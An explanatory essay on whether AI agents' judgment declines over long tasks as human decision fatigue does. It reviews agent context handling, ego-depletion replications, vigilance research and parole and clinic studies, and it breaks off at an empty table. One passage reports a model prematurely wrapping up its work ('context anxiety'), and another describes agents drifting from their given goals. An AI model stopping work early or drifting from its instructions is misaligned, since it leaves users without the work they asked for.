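# Whether AI agents' judgment declines over long tasks as in human fatigue

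## What fatigue means in people, and what can change in an AI agent during a long task

Decision fatigue is the claim that people make worse decisions after they have already made many. Researchers have looked for it in judges, doctors, nurses and financial forecasters. Engineers now describe something similar in AI agents, which are language models run in a loop of choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has written that on complex tasks an agent still "tends to go off the rails over time." Whether this is fatigue matters in practice, because a tired worker needs rest, while one working from muddled information needs better information. Anyone who checks the work also needs to know when it is most likely to be bad.

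AI agents now work long enough for a decline in judgment to matter. In a run that began in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent eleven days writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines of proof code. According to Anthropic's technical account, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. In earlier attempts, according to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The successful attempt used a new platform, which among other things kept a map of the theorems outside any single agent's memory, but gave the agents no rest. Because the platform changed several things at once, it is unclear which of them solved the problem. Shorter unattended tasks are more common. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's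 figure that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

### Fatigue in people

Mental fatigue is the broadest of the human terms. *The effects of intrinsic motivation on mental fatigue* defines it as a feeling and a psychobiological condition that follow long, demanding mental work. Attention and working memory typically suffer, and more rewarding activities become more attractive. In one theory, the work depletes a finite resource, and in another, the person loses the desire to continue. Massar, Csathó and Van der Linden (2018), in *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making*, describe a consensus that tired people are both less able and less willing to keep working.

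People can feel fatigued without performing worse. In *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control*, volunteers felt more fatigued after working at a demanding task for 32 minutes, but their speed and accuracy did not decline during it. Fatigue also depends on effort, not just time. *Computational signatures of exertion and rest* compared effortful trials with rest trials of the same length, and only the effortful ones raised people's ratings of fatigue.

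Decision fatigue is narrower. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, treat it as one instance of mental fatigue and spell out how it would have to work. Hard decisions take effort, prolonged effort becomes unpleasant, and the person then makes less of it, leaning on shortcuts and easy options. To get a testable prediction they turn to an economic model called rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of more information against the effort of obtaining it. In the model's standard form, the probability of choosing option i is

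P(i) = p_i · exp(v_i / λ) / Σ_j p_j · exp(v_j / λ)

Here v_i is the value of the option in the case at hand, p_i is how often the person picks that option across all cases, and λ is the cost of information. The model represents fatigue as a higher λ. For example, suppose an invented nurse rates 30% of callers urgent and 70% not urgent, and "urgent" is the better answer for the current caller by 2 units of value. The nurse chooses "urgent" 76% of the time when λ is 1, but only 41% of the time when λ is 4 and the nurse's habits are the same. The nurse knows as much medicine as before but has gathered less information about this caller, so the choice depends more on habit and, on this account, becomes more predictable.

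Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited store, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. The first task need not involve decisions; it could be resisting a plate of biscuits. *The Effect of Decision Fatigue on Food Choices*, a review, classes decision fatigue as a context-specific form of ego depletion, whereas Andersson and colleagues base their account of decision fatigue on the burden of effort. The difference matters because large replications have not found a depletion effect close to the size first reported. Someone who rejects the limited-store theory can still believe that long hours of making decisions make people careless.

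The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch. It occurs in tasks that require very little decision-making. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its laboratory study to N. H. Mackworth in 1948. In one classic task, people watched a clock-like pointer for an occasional double step, and the decline was robust after the first half hour.

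However, detections can drop for different reasons. The watcher may have become worse at telling signals from background, an ability that signal detection theory measures as d′, the distance between the distributions for signal and non-signal divided by their standard deviation. Or the watcher may tell them apart as well as before but need more evidence before reporting a signal, in which case false alarms should fall along with hits. Klein and Feltmate add that some people may stop attending to the display, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. Similarly, an agent that reports fewer bugs in the last hour of a code review may be noticing fewer, or it may need more evidence before it reports one.

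### How an agent works

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs the loop. It assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. It passes this to the model as tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each often a word or part of one. The model first writes out its reasoning, and the number of these reasoning tokens is a rough measure of effort. It then writes either a final reply or a request to use a tool, in this case to run the tests. The harness runs them, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The model next requests the file named in the error message, then an edit, then another test run. The loop ends when the model writes a reply with no tool request.

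*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each new prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt, with the latest material added at the end, so the context keeps growing. The context is all the text a model can see when it produces its next token, and the context window is its maximum length. If a job starts with 10,000 tokens and every step adds 2,000, a 200,000-token window is full after 95 steps. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls to answer a single request.

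Harnesses have two main ways of making room in the context. Compaction replaces earlier parts of the context with a summary so that the same session can continue. A context reset starts a fresh session that receives only saved files or a handover note. Either can lose information, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is difficult to know in advance which tokens the later steps will need. If the summary of our repair job leaves out that the obvious fix broke a second test, the agent may well try that fix again.

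None of this changes the model itself. Its weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed during a task, and it computes each token from the current context. Codex even makes every request stateless, so the server can run each step without storing the previous one. Sending the prompt from step 400 to the same model on a machine that had been idle for a week would give the same probabilities for the next token, apart from tiny numerical differences. Elapsed time alone therefore cannot tire a model. Time can affect it only through text, for instance when the harness inserts a clock reading or a count of the tokens left.

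Agents may still develop something like fatigue. Elapsed time alone does not seem to tire people either, if the comparison of effort and rest is right. During a long task, the text an agent sees and the state of its work change, and either change might affect its decisions as exertion affects a person's. The text grows longer and fills with old output and abandoned attempts. Models tend to do worse on the same task when the context is longer, an effect called context rot. In a coding task, the program also accumulates the agent's own edits, some of them wrong, and the remaining faults may be the hardest to find.

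Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a model as having an "attention budget" that every new token partly uses up. This loosely resembles ego depletion, but a depleted person is supposed to recover with time, whereas a model regains its budget immediately, but only when the harness deletes text.

The most fatigue-like behaviour that Anthropic has described is "context anxiety", in which a model wraps up its work too early as it nears what it takes to be the session's limit. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, this was so strong that compaction was not enough and the engineers had to use full resets. The trigger was an apparent limit on space, though to an observer the behaviour could have looked like a worker tiring at the end of a shift. It was gone when the engineers put Claude Opus 4.5 into the same harness.

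### Three claims that sound alike

People who say agents get worse over long tasks may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that agents fail more often on longer tasks. This can be true even of an agent that never declines. Suppose an agent's hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, stays at 1% throughout a task. It will finish a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

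Much of the best-known evidence is of this kind. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR also does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because the problems are separate. But decision fatigue should appear in a long series of separate cases, such as the calls a telephone nurse handles, so time horizons provide almost no evidence about it.

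METR reports results for GPT-5, a 2025 model with a time horizon of a little over two hours, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. This pattern seems to fit a model that can do some tasks and not others better than one that wears out at random along the way, although some kinds of task might reliably wear the model down.

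A stronger claim is that each decision is worse than the last, so the hazard rate rises as the work goes on. Showing this requires comparing early and late steps within tasks. Even if the later steps are worse, the cause might be a bad edit at step 20 that spoils everything built on it, rather than a decline in judgment. The agent may also drift, gradually departing from the goal, rules or standards it was given at the start. Drift can occur without any loss of alertness or effort, as when a wide-awake person strays from a brief or an agent works hard at the wrong thing.

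The strongest claim is that the worsening has the marks of fatigue.

### Five marks of fatigue

The human research suggests five things to look for in an agent's behaviour. The feeling of tiredness is not one of them, because even in people it is an unreliable guide to performance.

1. The person or agent handles the same case worse later than earlier.
2. Effort falls, and default choices become more common.
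3. A break restores performance.
4. Higher stakes, or a direct request to do better, partly restore it.
5. Different or harder cases arriving later do not explain the change.

Agents are in one way better subjects than people for comparing like cases. A nurse who hears the same caller twice will remember the first call, but an experimenter can give a problem to one copy of an agent at the start of a session and the same problem to a second copy, which hasn't seen it, at the end of a long one.

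Many human studies fail to rule out a change in the cases over the day. Schedulers may put simple appointments in the morning, and different patients may call at night. Andersson and colleagues were concerned enough about differences between callers that they dropped time of day as a measure of fatigue. Instead, they compared nurses on morning and afternoon shifts during the hours when the shifts overlapped and calls reached them more or less at random. The problem is worse for an agent repairing a program, since it may fix the easy faults first and leave the hard ones for later.

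Changes in effort are also hard to interpret. Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would more often give their own most common rating. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed and accepted its methods before the results were known. It set the required strength of evidence in advance at a Bayes factor above 10, meaning that the data had to be more than 10 times likelier under one hypothesis than under the other. They made no such prediction about the length of calls, because a tired nurse might ask fewer questions or might take longer over each one. The number of reasoning tokens an agent uses is ambiguous in the same way. An agent that writes less may be cutting corners, or it may already have worked out how the program is built, so a drop in effort is informative only if the answers also get worse.

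Breaks can restore people's performance. Mackworth found that a half-hour's rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or abolish the vigilance decrement. *Short-term cognitive fatigue effect on auditory temporal order judgments* uses longer pauses to test whether a decline in judging the order of sounds is due to fatigue. For an agent, a pause that leaves the context unchanged has no effect by itself, but editing the context can help considerably. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that automatically clearing old tool results improved performance by 29% on an internal set of search tasks, though some of that gain may have come from agents no longer running out of room in the context. A context reset goes further than human rest and is more like handing a worker's notes to a colleague. If performance recovers after a reset, that suggests the text in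 the context caused the decline.

The response to higher stakes is the least dependable sign of fatigue, because the results in people conflict. In *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, adding a reward late in the session lowered people's ratings of fatigue and raised their engagement. In *Dissociation between mental fatigue and motivational state during prolonged mental activity*, by Gergelyfi, Jacob and colleagues (2015), volunteers did Sudoku puzzles for two hours, and the size of a monetary reward did not change the effect of fatigue. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects* cites a study that may reconcile these results, in which motivation helped after two taxing tasks but helped less after four. According to *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, incentives work especially well when someone reminds people of them during the task.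 Urging alone did not help Mackworth's watchers. An agent's decline could therefore still resemble fatigue even if asking it to take more care has no effect. Improvement is also weak evidence, because the request adds new text at the end of the context and might have improved the agent's work in the first minute too. A more informative test is whether the same request helps more late in a session than early.

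## Laboratory tests of mental depletion in people

Most of the laboratory evidence for ego depletion comes from experiments in which people do two tasks in a row. Half of the volunteers first do a task that demands self-control, and the other half do an easier version. Everyone then does the same second task. If the group given the harder first task does worse on the second, the experimenters infer that the first task left them with less self-control.

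The psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the idea of ego depletion in 1998 with four experiments, which Baumgart and Rahal credit in *Ego Depletion* as its first demonstration. In one experiment, volunteers who had to resist chocolates and cookies before a difficult problem-solving exercise gave up much more easily than the others, according to Baumeister's account in Scientific American, *Self-Control*. In a more recent essay, *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister traces the idea to older research. Navy personnel watching sonar screens could not keep up their attention indefinitely, even with their lives at stake, and people who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both. The decline in the sonar watchers' attention is called a vigilance decrement, and it has proved much easier to reproduce than the effect of resisting cookies.

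In 2010 a team led by Martin Hagger pooled the published experiments in a meta-analysis. According to *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, the 198 experiments had 10,782 participants and an average effect of d = 0.62. The statistic d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.62 means that a random person from the depleted group does worse than a random person from the other group about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if depletion has no effect. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

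### How selective publication inflates an average

The average effect in published experiments can be far too high if journals prefer positive results. The 198 experiments had about 54 participants each, or 27 per group. With groups that small, a result is normally statistically significant only if the measured d is at least 0.55. If depletion had no effect and journals published only significant results in the predicted direction, the published average would be about 0.65. Producing 198 such results by chance would take about 8,000 experiments, so this scenario can't be the full explanation. But if the true effect were 0.2, about one experiment in ten would produce such a result, and the published average would be about 0.68. With this kind of selection, the published average is almost useless for estimating the size of the true effect.

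The actual filter against non-significant results was weaker, since 47 of the 198 experiments had such results, according to Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016) in *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*. But there was probably some filtering. Hagger recalls in *Developing an open science 'mindset'* that his own laboratory had trouble producing the effect before he began the meta-analysis, which covered only published work.

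Statisticians look for missing studies by checking whether small experiments report larger effects than big ones. Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, applied such methods to the 2010 data. They found very strong signs of publication bias, and their corrected effect was no different from zero. Carter and others reached a similar conclusion in 2015 with a different set of studies. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* objects that this later analysis discarded most of the published literature and relied on unpublished work from a few investigators, and that its broadest average effect was still 0.43.

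Baumeister argues more simply that if the positive findings were due to chance, there should be as many chance findings in the opposite direction, and there are almost none. This would be a good argument if researchers and journals were equally keen on both kinds of result, but a laboratory that finds people doing better on a task after resisting cookies is more likely to suspect a mistake. Statistical corrections cannot recover experiments that nobody reported, so researchers tried to settle the dispute with large new experiments whose methods they fixed in advance.

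### The large replications

Hagger and his colleague Nikos Chatzisarantis organised the first of these, which appeared in 2016. In 23 laboratories, 2,141 people did either a demanding or an easy version of a letter task, then a second computer task that required them to ignore distracting information. The science blogger Neuroskeptic reports in *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* that 22 of the laboratories predicted at least a small effect. The measured effect was d = 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15), compared with 0.69 in the experiment that supplied the procedure. Two laboratories found significant depletion, and one found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

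For *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), Dang, Barker and colleagues chose two tasks that had produced a sizeable effect (0.48) in an earlier preregistered experiment, one whose plan the researchers had recorded in advance. The first was a Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's lettering and ignore its meaning. In the depleting version, three-quarters of the 256 words clashed with their colour, such as "BLUE" in red, and in the easy version none did. The second task tested resistance to distraction. A flash on one side of the screen drew the eye, and a letter then appeared on the other side for a tenth of a second.

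Across 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, the effect of depletion on errors, the main measure, was d = 0.10, barely distinguishable from zero. It remained 0.10 after the team excluded participants who might have been answering at random, a step that was not in the original plan. The higher figure of 0.16 that people sometimes quote is the effect on reaction times after that exclusion. An experiment with 27 people in each group would detect an effect of 0.10 only about one time in twenty.

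*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) is the most telling of the three, partly because Kathleen Vohs has long collaborated with Baumeister. Critics had complained that the 2016 replication used unfamiliar tasks, so the team asked specialists in depletion to propose typical ones and had the participating laboratories rate them. Each of the 36 laboratories used one of two procedures, and together they tested 3,531 people.

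In one procedure, people crossed out every letter "e" in a text for seven minutes. For the next eight minutes, half continued, while the others had to break that habit and cross out an "e" only if the vowels around it met certain conditions. Everyone then tried to trace three figures without lifting the pen, which was impossible for two of them. In the other procedure, people spent five minutes writing a story about a trip, and half had to avoid words containing "a" or "n". Everyone then answered estimation questions, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

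The combined effect was d = 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The Bayes factor was 4.4 in favour of no effect over an effect of around 0.30. In the tracing task, depleted people gave up after about 985 seconds, compared with 1,012 for the others. The planned analysis excluded 30% of participants, mostly for errors, not being native speakers or using their phones. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, but a Bayesian analysis of the full sample did not clearly favour either a small effect or none.

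These results are hard to reconcile with the 2010 average. A few minutes of self-control may affect performance on the next task, but the estimated effect in these experiments was a tenth of a standard deviation or less.

### Whether the tasks were too weak

Defenders of ego depletion have replied that the replications never depleted anyone. Baumeister writes that depletion is a kind of fatigue, so shortening the tiring task leaves little to measure. He attributes the short tasks to money, since laboratories usually pay volunteers by the half-hour and have to fit the welcome, the instructions and both tasks into that time. He says that he suggested several procedures for the 2016 replication and that the organisers rejected all of them as unsuitable for a simple computerised test. The organisers used another team's procedure instead. According to Neuroskeptic, that team pointed out that its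 own volunteers were probably more invested, since they had received $20, swallowed a capsule that might have contained Ritalin and waited an hour for it to work.

In the study by Vohs and colleagues, people given the harder task rated it far more effortful (d = 1.64) and more frustrating (1.14), but they felt only a little more fatigued (0.24). Baumeister is therefore right that the tasks did not tire people much, but they did make people exert themselves, which the original theory said would deplete them. The writing task results are especially hard to reconcile with the theory. Avoiding two common letters raised people's ratings of effort by about three standard deviations, but the effect on their later performance was 0.01.

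The same study gives defenders some support, because the depletion effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue. But the researchers had not fixed the method for this analysis in advance, and they asked about fatigue only after the second task. Giving up on an impossible puzzle might have made people feel more tired, or they might have mentioned tiredness as an excuse. Fatigue was also not randomly assigned, so people who reported more of it may have differed from the others in other ways. Baumeister also cites a reanalysis of the 2016 data in which people depleted by the first task did worse, but those people may have differed from the others in other ways too.

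A better test uses a longer first task. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, used 30 to 40 minutes of the task with the distracting flash, followed by a Go/No-go task, in which people respond to most signals and hold back on others. In 14 samples totalling 2,078 people, some in laboratories and some online, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35. It hardly varied from sample to sample, and the Bayes factor in its favour was above 700. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen depleted person does worse than a randomly chosen person who is not depleted about 59% of the time. Duration is the likeliest reason the results differed from those of the earlier replications, but the comparison does not establish this because the tasks were also different.

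Baumeister thinks this settles the matter. He calls ego depletion perhaps the best replicated finding in social psychology and counts two complete successes and two partial ones among the multi-laboratory tests. That count is generous, because the complete success from before 2025, which he says "worked beautifully", is evidently the 12-laboratory test, which found an effect size of d = 0.10. He also complains that an editor had a positive result buried in an online supplement, but if he means the analysis of everyone tested by Vohs and colleagues, the paper's abstract reports it.

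The reply also casts doubt on Baumeister's own evidence, because most of the hundreds of earlier positive experiments he relies on used brief tasks too. If five or ten minutes is too short to deplete people, it is unclear what those experiments detected. Michael Inzlicht makes this point in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*. He took part in the study by Vohs and colleagues and helped develop a rival theory, but he finds the 2025 result convincing. He thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue and does nothing to support the thousand or so studies that used weak methods, each of which someone would have to repeat. Detecting the new effect reliably takes about 320 participants, roughly six times as many as the average experiment in the 2010 meta-analysis.

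The two sides are now closer than their rhetoric suggests. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review sympathetic to the theory, also recommends longer and stronger tasks "to ensure fatigue". They still disagree mainly about whether self-control has its own reserve. The 2025 experiment can't settle that, because half an hour of intense attention could wear people down in many ways.

### Long watches and lost sleep

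The best supported declines are in people who have kept watch for a long time or have lost sleep. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection of targets fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the tendency of performance to worsen with time on task one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. Klein and Feltmate describe a similar decline in rats and jumping spiders, and caffeine reduces it in both. Dolphins, however, have kept detecting sounds for 120 hours.

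The size of the decline in vigilance depends on what one measures. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, See and others found that watchers' ability to tell signals from background fell by an average of 0.71 between the start and end of a session. This figure is not directly comparable with the old, smaller one for ego depletion, because See's team divided the change by the error term for the effect of time. That term usually leaves out stable differences between people, so the result is larger than d would be.

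Part of that fall may also be an illusion. Suppose a watcher tells signals from background just as well at the end of a shift but has become more cautious. Hits drop from 93% to 84%, and false alarms drop from 0.6% to 0.1%. In a session with 100 non-signals, the experimenter will probably see at most one false alarm at either time. The usual formula then gives a lower sensitivity, because hits have visibly fallen and false alarms apparently haven't.

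Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which Thomson and others asked people to watch for words naming four-legged creatures. For one group, the researchers added lures, such as the names of creatures without four legs, to produce enough false alarms to measure. Comparing responses to targets and lures showed that people became more cautious as the task went on, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, did not decline. Fraulini and others have disputed Thomson and colleagues' argument, and Klein and Feltmate think it ignores much of the older literature. A later reanalysis of a large data set also found little evidence of lost sensitivity after accounting for lapses, when people do not respond at all.

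People can become more cautious during a watch without being tired, because they often begin by expecting more signals than there are and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this account. Some of the vigilance decrement is therefore sensible learning, even though it means people detect fewer signals.

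Sleep loss impairs performance even on short tasks. In the psychomotor vigilance task, people press a button as soon as a timer appears, and researchers usually count responses slower than half a second as lapses. Klein and Feltmate report moderate to large effects (roughly 0.5 to 0.8 or more on the conventional scale) from losing part or all of a night's sleep, even in three-minute versions of the task. These effects are well above anything the replications found after a few minutes of self-control. However, sleep loss changes the state in which a person starts the work, and an AI agent has no obvious equivalent.

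Researchers agree less about how long rested people can work hard before their performance declines. Inzlicht writes that fatigue typically shows after hours of effort, not minutes, and cites doctors who prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day. In laboratory tests, however, detection can fall within half an hour, and the 2025 experiment found an effect after only 30 to 40 minutes. Yet in *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control*, people worked for 32 minutes without a decline. The kind of task seems to matter as well as its length, and performance appears to decline most readily on tasks that require unbroken attention.

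### Unable or unwilling to continue

One explanation for declining performance is the limited-store theory behind ego depletion, which holds that effort uses up a resource. Baumeister and others have linked this resource to glucose. The opportunity-cost theory holds that no resource runs out, and that fatigue is a signal that further effort on a task may bring less than the same effort spent elsewhere (Schiessl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026, *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue*). A related theory by Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel holds that effort is unpleasant, so people who have exerted themselves become keener to stop and do something enjoyable.

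Offering rewards should help test these theories, because a reward should restore performance if people are merely unwilling to work, but not if their store is empty. Early depletion experiments found that a good incentive could restore performance, and Baumeister changed the theory in response. He now says that depleted people still have a reserve and are conserving it. They can draw on it when the stakes are high, as tired athletes can, but are "extra depleted" afterwards. Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Strength Model of Self-Regulation as Limited Resource*, accordingly distinguish mild depletion from severe depletion.

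The change makes the limited-store theory more plausible and harder to test. Recovery under reward now fits both theories, so researchers need to measure performance after the reward ends. Even a drop in performance then might not distinguish the theories, because under Inzlicht and Schmeichel's account, the extra effort would also make people more averse to continuing.

Other results are hard for one side or the other to explain. *When More Depletion Offsets the Ego Depletion Effect* reports that Chinese volunteers did worse after one self-control task but not after several, the reverse of what should happen if self-control drains a store. Vohs and colleagues found that people given the harder first task were as motivated on the second as those given the easier one, contrary to what Inzlicht and Schmeichel's theory predicts. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the experiment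 produced hardly any depletion to explain.

Experiments on sustained attention are more informative because performance does decline during them, so they can test whether a reward reduces the decline. Robison and Nguyen (2023) turned a simple reaction-time test into a game against two computerised opponents, and players slowed down less over the session than people taking the standard test. In a version without opponents, people who earned points slowed down less than people who did not. In *Piece-Rate Time-Based Incentives Improve Sustained Attention*, Garner, Shuman and Robison (2024) used time as the reward, which is close to what the opportunity-cost theory says people want. They told some volunteers that the length of the experiment would depend partly on how well they did. These volunteers still slowed down, but less than the others.

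As a task goes on, people let their minds wander more and turn more often to other media, which also fits the opportunity-cost theory. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe recent experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both habits and the decline in performance. But steady rewards throughout a task can raise performance from start to finish and leave the decline just as steep. Limited-store theorists can take this as a sign that something is running out, but motivation may also be falling, because there is less left to win as a session nears its end. On balance, part of the decline is unwillingness, because rewards can reduce it. The rest could be inability, or the rewards may have been too small.

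Breaks restore performance more consistently. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people who had a 30-second interruption every five minutes had a much smaller drop in detections than people who worked straight through, and their reactions slowed much less. In another, an interruption after 40 minutes made responses faster, and a longer interruption helped more.

Both theories predict that rest will help, but half a minute is a short time to restore a depleted mental resource. The telephone call that helped Mackworth's watchers was not really rest. Telling watchers how well they are doing can also reduce or remove the decline without giving them time to recover. These results suggest that much of the vigilance decrement comes from attention drifting from the task, and that almost anything that brings it back will help. They also make recovery after a short interruption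 a more reliable sign of human fatigue than recovery under reward.

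## Decisions by judges, doctors and nurses over a working day

Most laboratory tests of depletion last less than an hour, and the volunteers have little at stake. Judges, doctors and nurses decide one case after another all day, and other people's liberty or health depends on their decisions. If decision fatigue matters in practice, it should appear in records of those decisions. But the cases may also change over the day, which could produce a similar pattern.

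### Parole hearings in Israel

The best-known evidence comes from a study of parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced Israeli judges made over 50 days. Most were on requests for parole, and the rest were on requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped for a morning snack and for lunch. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day, but the rate fell to nearly zero by the end of each session. It returned to about 65% after each break.

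Danziger and colleagues suggest that tired judges default to refusing, which keeps things as they are. Refusing also takes less work. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, with written verdicts of 47 words, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for favourable rulings. When the researchers analysed the number of earlier cases and the minutes elapsed together, only the number of cases predicted refusals. This hints that deciding tires judges more than the passage of time does, but the two rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. The researchers also could not tell whether food or rest brought the recovery, because every break included a meal, and they had no measure of the judges' mental state.

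The effect is suspiciously large. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, estimates the fall from the first case to the last at d = 1.96, whereas large replications of ego depletion found about 0.10 or less. A pattern that strong should be hard to miss, yet of the 16 parole board members Danziger and colleagues asked, 15 thought the order of cases made no difference and one thought later prisoners did better. One reason may be that the near-zero approval rates come from the end of each session. Danziger and colleagues report a drop of about 45 percentage points when only 80% of the cases in each session are counted.

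The first critics questioned the order of the cases. Danziger and colleagues had reported that, with rare exceptions, it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disputed this in a reply later in 2011, after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge. According to Glöckner's summary, boards might try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. Those prisoners are less likely to get parole, so the approval rate would fall through each session and recover after the break even if the judges never tired. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer, but Glöckner points out that they did not report whether it was still as steep.

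Glöckner's own objection is that sensible timekeeping can produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will make fewer favourable rulings at the end of a session. Glöckner simulated a tireless, unbiased judge who hears 10,000 cases in random order and grants 36% of them. The simulated judge spends the same average time on each kind of ruling as the real judges did, and stops when the next case would take the session past an hour. With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that deserve a favourable ruling are short enough to start, compared with 46% of the others, so only about 13% of the cases that still fit are favourable. The long case that the judge put off comes first after the break and raises the approval rate there. The simulated approval rate fell from about 45% at the start of a session to almost nothing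 at the end.

The simulated judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the amount of paperwork. Danziger and colleagues say that the real judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When the simulated judge had no foresight either, the decline disappeared. A drop of about 15 points returned when Glöckner left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original team had done for its graph, and made consecutive rulings slightly alike. Glöckner estimated that these mechanisms could account for 15 to 45 points of the observed drop. They do not easily explain why approval started as high as 65%, or why the judges were so lenient first thing in the morning, when no case was left over from before a break.

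The parole judges probably did refuse more often as a session went on, but later data show a drop in approvals about half the size of the original one. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) covers 804 more rulings from the same setting, in which approval fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. The team includes two of the original authors. Officials told them that the prison service set the order of cases at random. Early and late cases were similar on 11 of the 12 characteristics the team checked, but later prisoners were less likely to have a lawyer, which was the difference critics had named. The team analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, among other checks, and concluded that lawyers did not explain the decline. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that timekeeping was the main cause.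 A confidentiality agreement stops the team from sharing the data, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

Most field studies show only that decisions changed, but Meier and colleagues also have some evidence that the decisions got worse. Each place further back in the queue raised a prisoner's chance of later returning to prison by about one percentage point, against an average of 42%. If the order was arbitrary, the late refusals harmed the public as well as the prisoners.

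This pattern doesn't prove that fatigue is the cause, since Meier and colleagues acknowledge that hunger or low mood could also produce it. The pattern also doesn't appear in every court. They describe a study of asylum judges who heard up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) summarises a study of 39,157 American-style pretrial release cases in which the effects were small and inconsistent.

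### Clinics and helplines

Researchers have studied decision fatigue far more in medicine than in the courts. In *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. About 45% of the tests for decision fatigue were significant. Chance would produce about 5% if clinicians' decisions stayed the same over a shift, so they often do seem to change. But if journals prefer positive results, the 45% figure is too high, and Maier and colleagues found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently.

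Loose definitions let almost any trend pass for fatigue. In a 2014 study by Linder and others, primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as the day went on. In a 2019 study by Hsiang and others, they ordered fewer cancer screenings for patients with later appointments. Both trends can be attributed to fatigue, because a prescription may be a quick way to satisfy a patient and skipping a screening test avoids a conversation. At an orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled an operation for about 40% of patients at the start of a half-day shift and about 20% at the end. If the share had risen instead, someone could have argued that operating was the easy option. Andersson and colleagues complain that it is seldom obvious beforehand which way fatigue should shift decisions, but easy to explain the result afterwards.

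Trinh, Hoover and Sonnenberg (2021), in *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making*, expected doctors to order fewer diagnostic tests per patient in the last hour of the day than in the first. Sixteen of the 20 doctors they studied did so on average, but for most of them the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Only four doctors showed a clear change after adjustment for the mix of patients, and one of those four ordered more tests at the end of the day, about 22 per patient in the last hour compared with about 15 in the first.

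The largest of these studies, *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026), covers about two million appointments with 317 doctors in Israeli military clinics. It compares the doctors' decisions at different hours on days when they saw at least 20 patients.

| Share of appointments ending in | 8:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
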